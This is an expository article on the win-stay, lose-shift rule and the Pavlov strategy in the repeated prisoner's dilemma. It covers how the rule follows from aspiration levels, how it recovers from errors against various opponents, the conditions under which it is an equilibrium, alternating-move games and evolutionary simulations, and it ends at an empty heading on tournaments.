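# Win-stay, lose-shift and Pavlov in repeated games, and why they settle for second-best outcomes

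## What is win-stay, lose-shift, and how does Pavlov follow from it?

Win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS) is a rule for choosing moves in a repeated situation. The player repeats the last move if it gave a good enough result and changes it otherwise. Psychology, statistics and game theory each have a version of the rule. The most famous strategy based on it in game theory is Pavlov, which is used in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

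The player has to remember one move and its payoff, and needs a standard for "well enough". This standard is called the aspiration level, and a payoff at or above it counts as a win. Posch, Pichler and Sigmund, in *The Efficiency of Adapting Aspiration Levels*, state that a player repeats a move if and only if the previous payoff was at least as high as the aspiration level. They call such a payoff "satisficing", a term from decision theory for accepting what is good enough instead of looking for the best. The definition doesn't depend on a particular game, and Posch (1997), in *Win Stay—Lose Shift*, studies it as a learning rule for games in general. A player with only two moves changes by switching to the other one, but with three or more, the rule also needs a way to pick the new move, for instance at random.

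### The prisoner's dilemma, once and repeated

In game theory, a game consists of players, the moves open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of moves. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, the mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the name and the story, in which a prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells and offers each a reward for confessing. Confessing is defecting, and staying silent is cooperating with the accomplice. Four letters stand for the payoffs, usually with the values below.

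| A player's own move | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | R = 3 (reward) | S = 0 (sucker's payoff) |
| Defect | T = 5 (temptation) | P = 1 (punishment) |

A player scores more by defecting whatever the other player does, getting 5 rather than 3 if the other cooperates and 1 rather than 0 if the other defects. But if both defect, they get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. *Learning to cooperate without awareness in multiplayer minimal social situations* (Colman, Pulford and colleagues, 2010) uses the same numbers to show that mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only outcome in which neither player can gain by changing their move alone. *The Social Life of Automata* (Sigmund, 1998) adds the condition 2R > T + S to the ordering T > R > P > S. This ensures that two players cannot beat steady cooperation by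 taking turns exploiting each other, which here would earn them an average of 2.5 each per round.

In a repeated game the same players meet in this situation many times, and each can base the next move on past rounds. It matters whether they know which round will be the last. García and van Veelen (2018), in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, give the standard argument. If both players know a round is the last, neither can be punished for defecting in it, so rational players defect. Nothing they do in the round before can then affect the last one, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Theorists therefore usually assume that each round is followed by another with a fixed probability w. The expected number of rounds is then 1/(1 − w), or 100 when w is 0.99.

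When the end of the game is uncertain, the best way to play depends on the opponent. In Sigmund's example, the best reply to someone who always cooperates is to defect every time. But against a player of Grim, who cooperates until the other player first defects and then never again, it is best to cooperate every time, provided w is large enough (above one half, with the payoffs in the table). So no strategy is best against everybody, and anyone who claims that Pavlov is "better" than some rival needs to say against which opponents.

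### Four numbers for a strategy

Many of the strategies that theorists compare are memory-one strategies, in which a player's next move depends only on what both players did in the last round. A round has four possible outcomes, so four probabilities of cooperating, one for each outcome, fully describe such a strategy. They are usually listed in the order CC, CD, DC, DD, with the player's own move first, so CD means "I cooperated and the other defected".

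| Strategy | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Pavlov | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, won the political scientist Robert Axelrod's first computer tournament for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and has been the standard of comparison ever since. The four numbers leave out the opening move, which García and van Veelen add as a fifth. If every entry is 0 or 1, there are 16 such strategies, or 32 counting the two possible openings. Entries between 0 and 1 describe players who choose partly at random, and they can also represent mistakes. A Pavlov player who makes the unintended move one time in a hundred (an error rate, ε, of 0.01) has the numbers (0.99, 0.01, 0.01, 0.99).

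### From the rule to Pavlov

WSLS produces the last row of the table when the aspiration level is above P and no higher than R, say at 2. The payoffs 5 and 3 are then wins, and 1 and 0 are losses. After CC the payoff is 3, a win, so the player stays with C. After CD it is 0, a loss, so the player shifts from C to D. After DC it is 5, a win, so the player stays with D. After DD it is 1, a loss, so the player shifts from D back to C. The probabilities of cooperating are therefore 1, 0, 0 and 1, which means the player cooperates exactly when both players made the same move last time.

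Other aspiration levels change which payoffs count as wins, so the same rule produces other strategies, which can be derived by the same calculation.

| Aspiration level | Payoffs that count as wins | Four numbers | What the player does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or less | all | (1, 1, 0, 0) | never changes |
| above 0, up to 1 | 5, 3, 1 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | cooperates only after mutual cooperation |
| above 1, up to 3 | 5, 3 | (1, 0, 0, 1) | Pavlov |
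| above 3, up to 5 | 5 | (0, 0, 0, 1) | cooperates only after mutual defection |
| above 5 | none | (0, 0, 1, 1) | changes every round |

The second row is Grim if the player cooperates on the first move. A player satisfied with a payoff of 1 has no reason to leave mutual defection, and one who wants more than 3 abandons mutual cooperation as soon as it occurs. Pavlov is WSLS in the prisoner's dilemma with an aspiration level between the punishment and the reward. Authors often use the two names interchangeably, which hides how much the behavior of WSLS depends on the aspiration level.

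Two Pavlov players cooperate by the third round at the latest, whatever their first moves. If both start with C, both win and stay. If both start with D, both lose and shift to C. If one cooperates and the other defects, the cooperator loses and shifts to D while the defector wins and stays with D. Both have now defected, so both lose and shift to C. The same sequence corrects mistakes. If one player defects by accident during a long run of cooperation, the payoffs are 5 and 0 in that round and 1 and 1 in the next, and then both players return to 3. After the same accident, two tit-for-tat players alternate defections until another mistake happens to break the pattern, as Sigmund points out.

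Colman and colleagues trace these sequences in a different game, Mutual Fate Control, which is the prisoner's dilemma with its two higher payoffs replaced by 1 and its two lower ones by 0. Each player's payoff depends entirely on the other player's choice. Players therefore have no temptation to defect, and all four outcomes are weak Nash equilibria, since a player who changes choice alone neither gains nor loses. The two games pose very different strategic problems, but they are identical for a Pavlov player, who stays after a payoff of either 5 or 3. For this reason, a Pavlov player does not leave mutual cooperation to pursue the temptation payoff, but also has no way to prefer a larger win to a smaller one.

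The rule also requires little information. As the forum post *Pavlov Generalizes* observes, a player can follow Pavlov-like rules just by noticing whether things are going well or badly. A tit-for-tat player must know that there is another player, see what that player did, and know which moves count as cooperation in the game at hand. This difference is easy to miss in the prisoner's dilemma, where the moves are already labelled C and D, but it shows in games where the moves have no labels.

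### What "reactive" means

In the technical sense, which is narrower than the everyday one, a reactive strategy responds only to the other player's last move. Apart from the opening move, two probabilities define it: p for cooperating after the other has cooperated, and q for cooperating after the other has defected. García and van Veelen note that any reactive strategy can be written as a memory-one strategy by repeating the pair, which gives (p, q, p, q). Tit-for-tat has this form, with p = 1 and q = 0, and so do the two unconditional strategies. Pavlov does not, because its response also depends on the player's own last move. The other player cooperated in both CC and DC, but a Pavlov player cooperates after CC and defects after DC.

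A backward-looking rule is any rule that sets the next move from past moves and payoffs alone, without forecasting or planning. WSLS and tit-for-tat are both backward-looking, as is a rule that bases the next move on the average payoff over the last thousand rounds. A player who follows such a rule may remember many rounds but never considers what would happen if both players did something else.

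### A rule with several discoverers

The idea behind WSLS is much older than game theory. Edward Thorndike's law of effect, first published in 1898, holds that an animal becomes more likely to repeat a response that brought satisfaction and less likely to repeat one that brought discomfort. Colman and colleagues regard WSLS as essentially a formalisation of this law. But Thorndike thought the bond between a situation and a response changed by degrees, and changed more when the satisfaction or discomfort was greater, whereas under WSLS a single payoff determines the next move.

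Robbins (1952), in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, gave an exact version in statistics. He imagined a person who has two coins of unknown bias and receives a dollar for every head. His first rule was to start with either coin at random, keep the same coin after heads, and switch after tails. If the coins land heads with probabilities α and β, the long-run share of heads under this rule is (α + β − 2αβ)/(2 − α − β). Robbins compared this with the earnings of someone who knew which coin was better and always tossed it. The rule earns at most about 17.2 cents less per toss. The gap is largest when one coin never lands heads and the other does so about 58.6 percent of the time, because every tail on the good coin is then followed by a wasted toss on the useless one. Picking a coin at random and keeping it can lose as much as 50 cents a toss on average.

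So the rule was clearly better than ignoring the results, but it remained imperfect however long the tossing went on. Robbins also described a rule that avoids this lasting loss. The player tosses whichever coin has the better average so far, except at prearranged and increasingly rare moments set aside for trying each coin. Over time, the loss per toss shrinks to zero. This rule relies on a longer memory and deliberate experimenting, both of which WSLS lacks.

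The social psychologists John Thibaut and Harold Kelley brought the rule into the study of interaction in 1959. They wanted to explain experiments in which pairs of people gradually learned to reward each other, although neither knew that the other existed. Anatol Rapoport and Albert Chammah rediscovered it in 1965, in their work on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and called it Simpleton. The mathematicians David and Vivian Kraines rediscovered it again in 1989 and named it Pavlov because it resembles a reflex. They applied the name to a whole family of strategies, whose players raise or lower their probability of cooperating in steps according to the last payoff. *Evolution of Learning among Pavlov Strategies in a Competitive Environment with Noise* (Kraines and Kraines, 1995) still uses the name for the family. WSLS in the prisoner's dilemma is the family's extreme member, in which one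 round moves the player from certain cooperation to certain defection or back. The Kraineses had at first thought little of this member and had remarked that it deserved the name Simpleton.

Pavlov's reputation changed when Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund's *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat* (1993) reported that it did unexpectedly well in simulated evolution. Since then, most of the literature on the rule has been about cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

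### The stag hunt

Win-stay, lose-shift looks good in the prisoner's dilemma partly because mutual defection, the outcome both players should want to leave, also disappoints both of them. In other games, players may be satisfied with an outcome they should want to leave. A coordination game has several Nash equilibria, outcomes from which no player gains by changing alone, and the players' problem is to arrive at the same one. A simple example is the stag hunt, based on a passage in Rousseau. Two hunters each choose between stag, which takes both of them to catch, and hare, which either can catch alone. With the payoffs in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, hunting stag together gives each hunter 4, hunting hare gives 3 whatever the other does, and hunting stag alone gives 0. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are Nash equilibria, although each hunter would prefer the first.

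Suppose two players, each with an aspiration level of 3, play both games. In the prisoner's dilemma they are Pavlov players. Mutual defection pays them 1 each, so they both shift to cooperation and stay there, earning 3 each, the most they can earn together. If they begin the stag hunt with hare, they also receive 3 each. Both count that as a win and stay, so they never find out that 4 was available. Posch and colleagues ask "when can satisficing become optimising?" In this example, the question is why a rule that gets the players out of mutual defection within a round leaves them hunting hare for good, and what they would have to add to it to reach the stag.

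## How does Pavlov fare against different opponents?

Pavlov's reputation rests largely on what happens after a mistake. If the error rate ε is small, two mistakes rarely come close together, so the table shows how long the effects of a single mistake last against each of four opponents. The Pavlov player defects by accident in round 1, and each pair of letters gives the Pavlov player's move first.

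| Opponent | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pavlov | DC | DD | CC | CC | CC |
| Always cooperate | DC | DC | DC | DC | DC |
| Always defect | DD | CD | DD | CD | DD |
| Tit-for-tat | DC | DD | CD | DC | DD |

### Against another Pavlov player

Two Pavlov players need only one round of mutual defection to get back to cooperation. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, both get 1 in that round, which counts as a loss, so both shift to C in the next. If only one of them shifted, that player would get 0, and the pair would again have one player cooperating and the other defecting, as they did before the mutual defection.

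Another slip during the recovery only delays it. If one player cooperates by accident in round 2, the outcome is again one cooperation and one defection, and the players return to CC in the same two steps.

The loss from the repair falls entirely on the player who didn't slip. The player who slipped earns 5 + 1 = 6 over the two rounds, the same as they would have earned from two rounds of cooperation, while the other earns 0 + 1 = 1. Since either player may slip, each earns about 3 − 5ε per round in the long run, or 2.95 if one move in a hundred is a mistake. This follows from the general formula for small error rates, R + ε(T + 2P + S − 4R), which Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2007) derive in *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?*.

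Most of the joint loss comes from the round of mutual defection, and some strategies avoid that round. Hauert and Stenull (2002), in *Simple Adaptive Strategy Wins the Prisoner's Dilemma*, used simulated evolution to find rules they call Adaptor. An Adaptor player keeps a running score of past outcomes and cooperates while the score stays within a middle range. In the version that evolved for short games, a player who has defected by mistake cooperates in the next round while the other defects once, and then both cooperate. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, one percent errors and games of ten rounds on average, two Adaptor players each earned 2.966 per round, compared with 2.951 for two Pavlov players. Adaptor's advantage is small, and an unlucky run of mistakes can leave two Adaptor players stuck in mutual defection.

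### Against players who never adapt

A Pavlov player who meets an unconditional cooperator keeps cooperating at first, because a payoff of 3 counts as a win. If the Pavlov player defects by accident, it gets 5, which is also a win, so it keeps defecting. This exploitation is a by-product of the rule, and a second accident by either player ends it. If the Pavlov player cooperates by mistake, it gets 3 and continues to cooperate. If the cooperator defects by mistake, both get 1 and the Pavlov player shifts back to cooperation.

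A slip by either player therefore switches the pair between mutual cooperation and exploitation. Slips are equally likely in both conditions, so over a long game the pair spends half the time in each. The Pavlov player averages (R + T)/2 = 4 and the cooperator (R + S)/2 = 1.5. With a one percent error rate, roughly fifty rounds pass between switches, so it can take many rounds to reach these averages. In Hauert and Stenull's ten-round games, the Pavlov player earned only 3.097 against a cooperator, while the long-run average for their payoffs would be about 3.5.

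Constant defectors exploit Pavlov players, just as Pavlov players exploit unconditional cooperators, but they don't need a mistake to start. The Pavlov player cooperates and gets 0, shifts to D and gets 1, then shifts back to C and gets 0 again. Both payoffs count as losses, so the player keeps changing moves. The Pavlov player averages (P + S)/2 = 0.5, while the defector averages (P + T)/2 = 3. A mistake by either player only changes the timing. A tit-for-tat player gets 0 once against a constant defector and then defects too, for a long-run average close to 1.

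The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds random players to the opponents against whom Pavlov does poorly. If the other player tosses a fair coin each round, a Pavlov player also cooperates half the time and averages 2.25 per round. Defecting throughout would average 3, but a player who looks only at the last round can't tell that the opponent isn't responding.

### Against tit-for-tat and its generous version

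Two players who can each cooperate with their own kind may still fail to cooperate with each other, as Pavlov and tit-for-tat do after a single slip. If the Pavlov player defects by mistake, the tit-for-tat player retaliates in the next round while the Pavlov player repeats D, and both get 1. The Pavlov player then shifts to C, but the tit-for-tat player copies the last defection, so the Pavlov player gets 0. In the next round the Pavlov player shifts to D and the tit-for-tat player returns to C. The outcomes DC, DD and CD (Pavlov's move first) then repeat, and each player averages (T + P + S)/3 = 2. A slip by the tit-for-tat player starts the same cycle.

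Only another slip can end the cycle. Either player can slip at any of its three positions, and only two of these six possible slips restore mutual cooperation. A cooperating pair is therefore three times as likely, on average, to enter the cycle in a given round as a cycling pair is to leave it, and in the long run the players spend a quarter of the rounds in each of the four outcomes. Both average (T + R + P + S)/4 = 2.25, the same as if they chose every move by coin toss.

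Two tit-for-tat players also average 2.25, but through a different pattern of play. When a slip ends their alternating defections, they either return to cooperation or fall into mutual defection, which lasts until another slip. Over a long game, they both cooperate in a quarter of the rounds, both defect in a quarter and alternate in the remaining half. These proportions stay the same however small ε is, because rarer slips delay the recovery as much as the damage.

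Versions of Pavlov that adjust their probability of cooperating in small steps eventually reach almost constant cooperation with tit-for-tat, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia. But the time this takes grows exponentially with the number of steps.

Generous tit-for-tat uses forgiveness as a remedy. A player using it answers cooperation with cooperation but also cooperates after some of the other player's defections. The encyclopedia gives the economist Per Molander's formula for the share of defections to forgive, which is the smaller of 1 − (T − R)/(R − S) and (R − P)/(T − P). With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, this is one third, although the encyclopedia puts it at 25 percent.

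Against a generous player, the Pavlov player's slip starts the same cycle as before, but this time the cycle can end without another slip. Each time both have defected, the Pavlov player shifts to C, and with probability one third the generous player forgives in the same round, which restores cooperation. This takes about ten rounds on average. Forgiveness can also come too early, while the Pavlov player is still winning with D, and then it only gives the Pavlov player another 5 points. After such a slip, Pavlov players end up about 3 points short of what steady cooperation would have earned them, and their generous opponents 15.5 points short. Since cooperation returns without a second slip, both players' averages still approach 3 as mistakes become rare.

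Imhof and colleagues write that generous tit-for-tat corrects mistakes less efficiently than Pavlov. This is true of the number of rounds, since two generous players need three on average to recover from a slip, including the round with the slip, and two Pavlov players need two. But the generous players lose fewer points, an average of 3 between them compared with 5 for the Pavlov players, because they never have to defect together.

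### The averages compared

The next table gives the long-run averages as the error rate approaches zero. Imhof and colleagues derived the averages for the first four opponents. The averages for generous tit-for-tat follow because the players recover from every error without needing another error.

| Opponent | Pavlov player earns | Opponent earns | A tit-for-tat player would earn |
|---|---|---|---|
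| Pavlov | R = 3 | R = 3 | (T + R + P + S)/4 = 2.25 |
| Always cooperate | (R + T)/2 = 4 | (R + S)/2 = 1.5 | R = 3 |
| Always defect | (P + S)/2 = 0.5 | (P + T)/2 = 3 | P = 1 |
| Tit-for-tat | (T + R + P + S)/4 = 2.25 | (T + R + P + S)/4 = 2.25 | (T + R + P + S)/4 = 2.25 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | R = 3 | R = 3 | R = 3 |

A Pavlov player does better than a tit-for-tat player against Pavlov players and unconditional cooperators, and worse only against constant defectors. If every opponent is either a Pavlov player or a constant defector, Pavlov earns more than tit-for-tat as long as defectors make up less than 60 percent. Always defecting would earn even more against this mixture, because it gets 3 against Pavlov players, the same as Pavlov does, and 1 instead of 0.5 against defectors. With these payoffs, Pavlov players don't punish defection enough to make it unprofitable.

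### When Pavlov is an equilibrium

To see how much punishment is enough, suppose players value a payoff one round ahead at δ times its present value. This discount factor enters the calculation in the same way as the probability that another round will follow. Two Pavlov players are cooperating, and one of them considers defecting once on purpose and then following the rule again. The payoffs would be T, P, R, R and so on, in place of R in every round. The player gains T − R now and loses R − P one round later, so defecting does not pay if

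T − R ≤ δ(R − P).

A player who always defects against Pavlov gets T, P, T, P and so on. This repeats the same trade every two rounds, so the condition also covers constant defection.

It also makes Pavlov a good reply after a mistake. When one player has just defected on the other, both players defect next under Pavlov. A player who cooperated instead would get S rather than P and would only delay the return to cooperation. Game theorists call a pair of strategies subgame perfect if neither player can gain by abandoning their strategy after any history, including ones that only a mistake could produce. Pavlov meets this standard whenever the inequality holds. Tit-for-tat generally does not, because after an accidental defection a patient victim does better to ignore it and earn 3 a round than to retaliate and alternate between 5 and 0.

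With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the most familiar in the literature, the inequality becomes 2 ≤ 2δ, which is false for every δ below 1. These payoffs are exactly on the boundary where Pavlov stops being an equilibrium. *The Evolutionary Robustness of Forgiveness and Cooperation* (2012) gives the requirement for subgame perfection as 2R > T + P, and here both sides equal 6.

A patient player gains little by always defecting against Pavlov. At δ = 0.99, a constant defector gets the equivalent of 3.01 a round, while cooperation would bring 3. Mistakes increase the advantage of defecting. In Imhof and colleagues' formulas, where ε is the error rate, a defector facing a Pavlov player gets 3 − 1.5ε a round, and a Pavlov player facing another Pavlov player gets 3 − 5ε. With one percent errors, these payoffs are 2.985 and 2.95, so even a player who doesn't discount future rounds would do better by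 defecting.

Other payoffs can make the inequality easier to satisfy. In the donation game, a player who cooperates pays a cost c to give the other a larger benefit b. Park, Nowak and Hilbe (2022), in *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints*, write its payoffs as T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c. The inequality then becomes c ≤ δ(b − c), which some δ below 1 satisfies only if b is greater than 2c. If the benefit is three times the cost, δ must be at least one half. Meeting this condition doesn't guarantee that a population will adopt Pavlov, which in some models requires a higher ratio of benefit to cost.

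Tit-for-tat deters deliberate defection more easily than Pavlov does. A player who defects once against a tit-for-tat player must accept S in the next round to restore cooperation, but would get P against a Pavlov player. In the donation game without mistakes, δ ≥ c/b is therefore sufficient for tit-for-tat to deter defection, a threshold of one third when the benefit is three times the cost. The round of mutual defection that lets Pavlov players restore cooperation quickly also makes their punishment mild.

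The punishment can be made longer. *Equilibrium Thresholds in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with State Costs* (2026) describes an automaton that cooperates only after N consecutive rounds of mutual defection and restarts this sequence if the other player defects later. With N = 1, it is Pavlov with an opening defection. Ignoring discounting and any cost of a more complicated strategy, N rounds are enough to deter defection if N(R − P) is at least T − R. With discounting, N = 2 and payoffs of T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, the condition becomes 2 ≤ 2(δ + δ²), which holds when δ is at least about 0.62. As N grows without limit, this threshold falls to one-half, the same as for Grim. Each added round strengthens the deterrent but also increases the payoff lost after an accidental defection.

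Pavlov deters defection less effectively when it responds with a delay. *Memory-two strategies forming symmetric mutual reinforcement learning equilibrium in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (2021) examines a player who applies Pavlov's rule to the outcome of two rounds ago. If 2R > T + P, this delayed version is an equilibrium when δ > √((T − R)/(R − P)). In the donation game with b = 3c, the threshold is about 0.71, compared with 0.5 for ordinary Pavlov.

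### When the players take turns

In the games discussed so far, both players move at once. People who do each other favors usually take turns, and Park and colleagues point out that vampire bats sharing blood and ibises leading a flock do too. Marcus Frean's *The prisoner's dilemma without synchrony* and Sigmund and Nowak's *The alternating prisoner's dilemma*, both from 1994, examined games in which players take turns. Pavlov no longer repairs errors in these games.

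Suppose Ann and Ben are both Pavlov players who move alternately and have been cooperating, and Ann defects by accident. Ben had cooperated, so he counts a loss and defects. Ann sees that both have defected, counts a loss and shifts to cooperation. Ben moves next and sees his own defection and her new cooperation, which is a win, so he keeps defecting. Ann then counts a loss and goes back to defecting. They never return to mutual cooperation because they never judge the same pair of moves. If they moved simultaneously, both would count the mutual defection as a loss and shift to cooperation together.

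When two Pavlov players alternate moves, each cooperates (C) if the previous two moves were the same and defects (D) if they differed. If one player defects by mistake during full cooperation, the sequence from that move on is D, D, C, D, D, C and so on. Each player then cooperates once in three turns until another mistake happens to restore full cooperation. Over a long game with rare mistakes, the players cooperate on half of all moves, the same rate as if they had tossed coins.

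Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues (2013), in *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, calculated payoffs for games of 100 rounds with b = 3, c = 1 and five percent errors. Perfect cooperation would earn each player 200. Two Pavlov players earned 106.5 each, and two tit-for-tat players 104.5. Oddly, a tit-for-tat player and a Pavlov player earned more together, 176.7 and 162.3 respectively. When they alternate moves, the Pavlov player shifts to cooperation after both have defected, and the tit-for-tat player copies it, whereas when they move simultaneously they get stuck after an error.

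Among the six main strategies that Zagorsky and colleagues compare, unconditional cooperators scored highest against their own kind, at 190 each, and Forgiver players came second, at 174.8. Forgiver's four numbers are (1, 0, 1, 1), so it differs from Pavlov only after DC, when a Forgiver player cooperates and a Pavlov player keeps defecting. This lets Ben respond to Ann's return to cooperation by cooperating too, but he also gives up exploiting unconditional cooperators.

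Even Forgiver is not an equilibrium once mistakes occur. Without mistakes, Pavlov can sustain cooperation in the alternating game under the same condition as in the simultaneous one, that b is at least 2c. With mistakes, Park and colleagues prove that no memory-one strategy can sustain cooperation if its cooperation probabilities are all zero or one. Players using the remaining strategies cooperate after the other player has cooperated. After mutual defection, they cooperate with a probability close to 1 − c/b when mistakes are rare. A lower probability would give an advantage to players who always cooperate, and a higher one to tit-for-tat players. Sigmund and Nowak found that win-stay, lose-shift can also succeed in the alternating game if players remember more than their last encounter.

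## Does Pavlov prevail when strategies evolve or are learned?

In an evolutionary model, the members of a population use various strategies, those who earn more leave more offspring or imitators, and occasionally a mutant with a new strategy appears. What a strategy earns changes as the mix of strategies changes, so the payoffs between pairs of strategies don't alone determine which strategy will become common. Constant defectors, for example, do well among unconditional cooperators but badly once the cooperators have gone.

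In *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat*, Nowak and Sigmund simulated populations of players with probabilistic strategies, subject to mutation and selection. They attributed Pavlov's success to two advantages over tit-for-tat: its players recover from mistakes and exploit unconditional cooperators.

Pavlov's exploitation of unconditional cooperators protects cooperation by keeping them rare. An unconditional cooperator among Pavlov players averages only (R + S)/2 per round, while the Pavlov players get about R from each other. Among tit-for-tat players, unconditional cooperators earn at least as much as everyone else, so their numbers can grow until defectors have many of them to exploit.

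### Thresholds in a finite population

Imhof and colleagues calculated the outcome of this kind of competition exactly for a few strategies. Their population has a fixed size N, and its members play very long repeated games with occasional mistakes. At each step one member reproduces, with a probability proportional to its fitness, which is a constant baseline plus its payoff from the game. The offspring replaces a randomly chosen member and usually inherits its parent's strategy, but with a small probability it gets a different one at random. If the baseline is large, the game has little influence on who reproduces, which biologists call weak selection.

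When mutations are very rare, the descendants of one mutant take over or die out before the next mutant appears, so everyone uses the same strategy nearly all the time. A strategy's success is the share of time that everyone uses it. In the table, a strategy "prevails" if this share approaches 100 percent as the population grows. The payoffs come from the donation game, in which a player who cooperates loses c and the other player gains b.

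| Strategies in the model | Which one prevails |
|---|---|
| Always defect, tit-for-tat | Tit-for-tat, whenever b > c |
| Always defect, tit-for-tat, always cooperate | Always defect |
| Always defect, Pavlov (with or without always cooperate) | Pavlov if b/c is above 3 and selection is weak enough; always defect if b/c is below 3 |
| All four | Pavlov if b/c is above 2; always defect if it is below 2 |

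The threshold of 3 follows from the average payoffs. Ignoring mistakes, two Pavlov players earn b − c each per round and two defectors earn 0. When a Pavlov player meets a defector, the Pavlov player averages −c/2 and the defector b/2. If a share x of the population plays Pavlov, Pavlov players earn more than defectors when

x(b − c) − (1 − x)c/2 > xb/2, or x > c/(b − c).

At b = 3c this tipping point is one half. With a larger benefit, Pavlov has the advantage even when it makes up slightly less than half of the population, which makes it risk dominant. Both strategies resist a few invaders, so the population switches strategies only when the invaders' share passes the tipping point by chance. Under weak selection, the switch is more often to the strategy that needs the smaller share. Under strong selection, the critical ratio b/c is higher, about 3.6.

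Tit-for-tat lowers the threshold because Pavlov players no longer have to displace the defectors. Tit-for-tat players lose almost nothing to defectors and earn (b − c)/2 per round with each other, so a few of them can take over a population of defectors. Pavlov players can then replace the tit-for-tat players. The only remaining condition is that defectors can't invade a population of Pavlov players, which holds if b − c > b/2, or b > 2c. If b < 2c, defectors earn more than Pavlov players in any mixture of the two. Imhof and colleagues therefore describe tit-for-tat as the catalyst of cooperation and Pavlov as its target.

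They had no proof for populations that also include generous tit-for-tat, so they computed examples. The next table gives the most common strategies for 10,000 players, a cost of 1 and a baseline fitness of 10.

| Generous tit-for-tat | b = 1.5 | b = 2 | b = 2.5 | b = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Defect 97% | Defect 92% | Pavlov 97% | Pavlov 100% |
| Forgives 1 in 10 | Generous 63%, defect 36% | Generous 67%, defect 30% | Pavlov 94% | Pavlov 100% |
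| Forgives 1 in 3 | Defect 95% | Generous 49%, defect 46% | Pavlov 93% | Pavlov 100% |
| Forgives 1 in 2 | Defect 98% | Defect 89% | Pavlov 96% | Pavlov 100% |

A simple calculation explains the two left-hand columns of the table. If generous players forgive a share q of defections, a constant defector gets qb per round from them, while generous players get b − c from each other. They can keep defectors out only if q is below 1 − c/b, which is one third when b is 1.5 and one half when b is 2. In the table, generous players are common only where they forgive less than this. So at low benefits, moderately generous players can sustain cooperation where Pavlov players can't, and Pavlov takes over between b = 2 and b = 2.5.

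All of these figures assume that mutations are rare. *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (2023) examines mutation rates high enough to keep the population diverse. In its simulations, intermediate mutation rates could produce high levels of cooperation even as b/c approached 1, where a uniform population of Pavlov players could not last.

### All sixteen memory-one strategies

Imhof and colleagues chose four strategies by hand. In *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*, Baek, Jeong and colleagues (2016) used a similar model with 100 players and one percent errors, but included all 16 deterministic memory-one strategies. When the cost of cooperation was low, Pavlov was the most common strategy, with an average share of 26.0 percent, compared with 10.9 percent for always defect. When the cost was more than half the benefit, always defect led with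 26.6 percent and Pavlov had 7.8 percent. The threshold near b/c = 2 thus reappears in the larger set, but Pavlov's share came close to 100 percent only when the cost was low and payoffs strongly affected reproduction.

If players can respond only to the other player's last move, there are just four deterministic strategies, and Pavlov isn't among them. The population then cycles from defectors to tit-for-tat players to unconditional cooperators and back to defectors. In one example, defectors held the population 61.9 percent of the time, because a lone tit-for-tat player has no advantage among them and needs a second one to benefit from cooperating. The other stages end more easily, since a single unconditional cooperator does better than the tit-for-tat players around it, and a single defector does better than the cooperators.

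Baek and colleagues also let players choose their moves partly at random. This helped among reactive strategies because it made generous tit-for-tat possible. Under weak selection, a generous strategy was the most favored when the cost was below about a quarter of the benefit. Among memory-one strategies, a close relative of Pavlov was the most favored up to a cost of about 0.45 of the benefit. Remembering one's own last move therefore widened the range of costs at which cooperation did well.

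This relative has the numbers (1, 0, 0, x), so its players return to cooperation after mutual defection only with probability x, which makes them harder to exploit. Without mistakes, a constant defector averages bx/(1 + x) against such a player. This is less than the b − c from mutual cooperation if x is below b/c − 1. When b = 1.5c, x has to be below one half. With the familiar payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, any x below 1 is enough, so slightly hesitant Pavlov players can keep out defectors in a game where strict Pavlov players are on the edge of being invaded.

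But hesitation also slows recovery from mistakes. Mutants with a higher x recover faster and can spread among players with a lower x, which makes the population easier for defectors to exploit. Perhaps for this reason, randomness didn't noticeably extend the range in which Pavlov-like play was favored. At low costs, players cooperated less when they could randomize than when they had to follow one of the 16 fixed rules.

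Oddly, the most favored strategy at intermediate costs was (0, 1, 0, 0), whose players cooperate only after the other player has exploited them. Constant defectors would easily invade a population of such players. But Baek and colleagues drew new strategies evenly from all possible probabilities, so mutants who defect with certainty after every outcome almost never appeared, and nearly all the mutants that did appear fared badly. When they drew more mutants from near the extremes of 0 and 1, and also made mistakes rarer, cooperation increased considerably at intermediate costs. A strategy's success in such a model depends on which mutants the modeller introduces and how often.

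Generous strategies also include more than the version of tit-for-tat in the earlier table. In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson showed that players using certain memory-one strategies, called zero-determinant strategies, can force a fixed linear relation between their own average payoff and the opponent's, whatever the opponent does. Some of these strategies are extortionate and guarantee their users a larger share of any gain over mutual defection. Others are generous, so their users bear more of the loss when average payoffs fall short of those from mutual cooperation. Extortioners do poorly in evolving populations because they do badly against each other. Generous players do well in all but very small populations, and in some conditions they outperform Pavlov.

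### Tournaments

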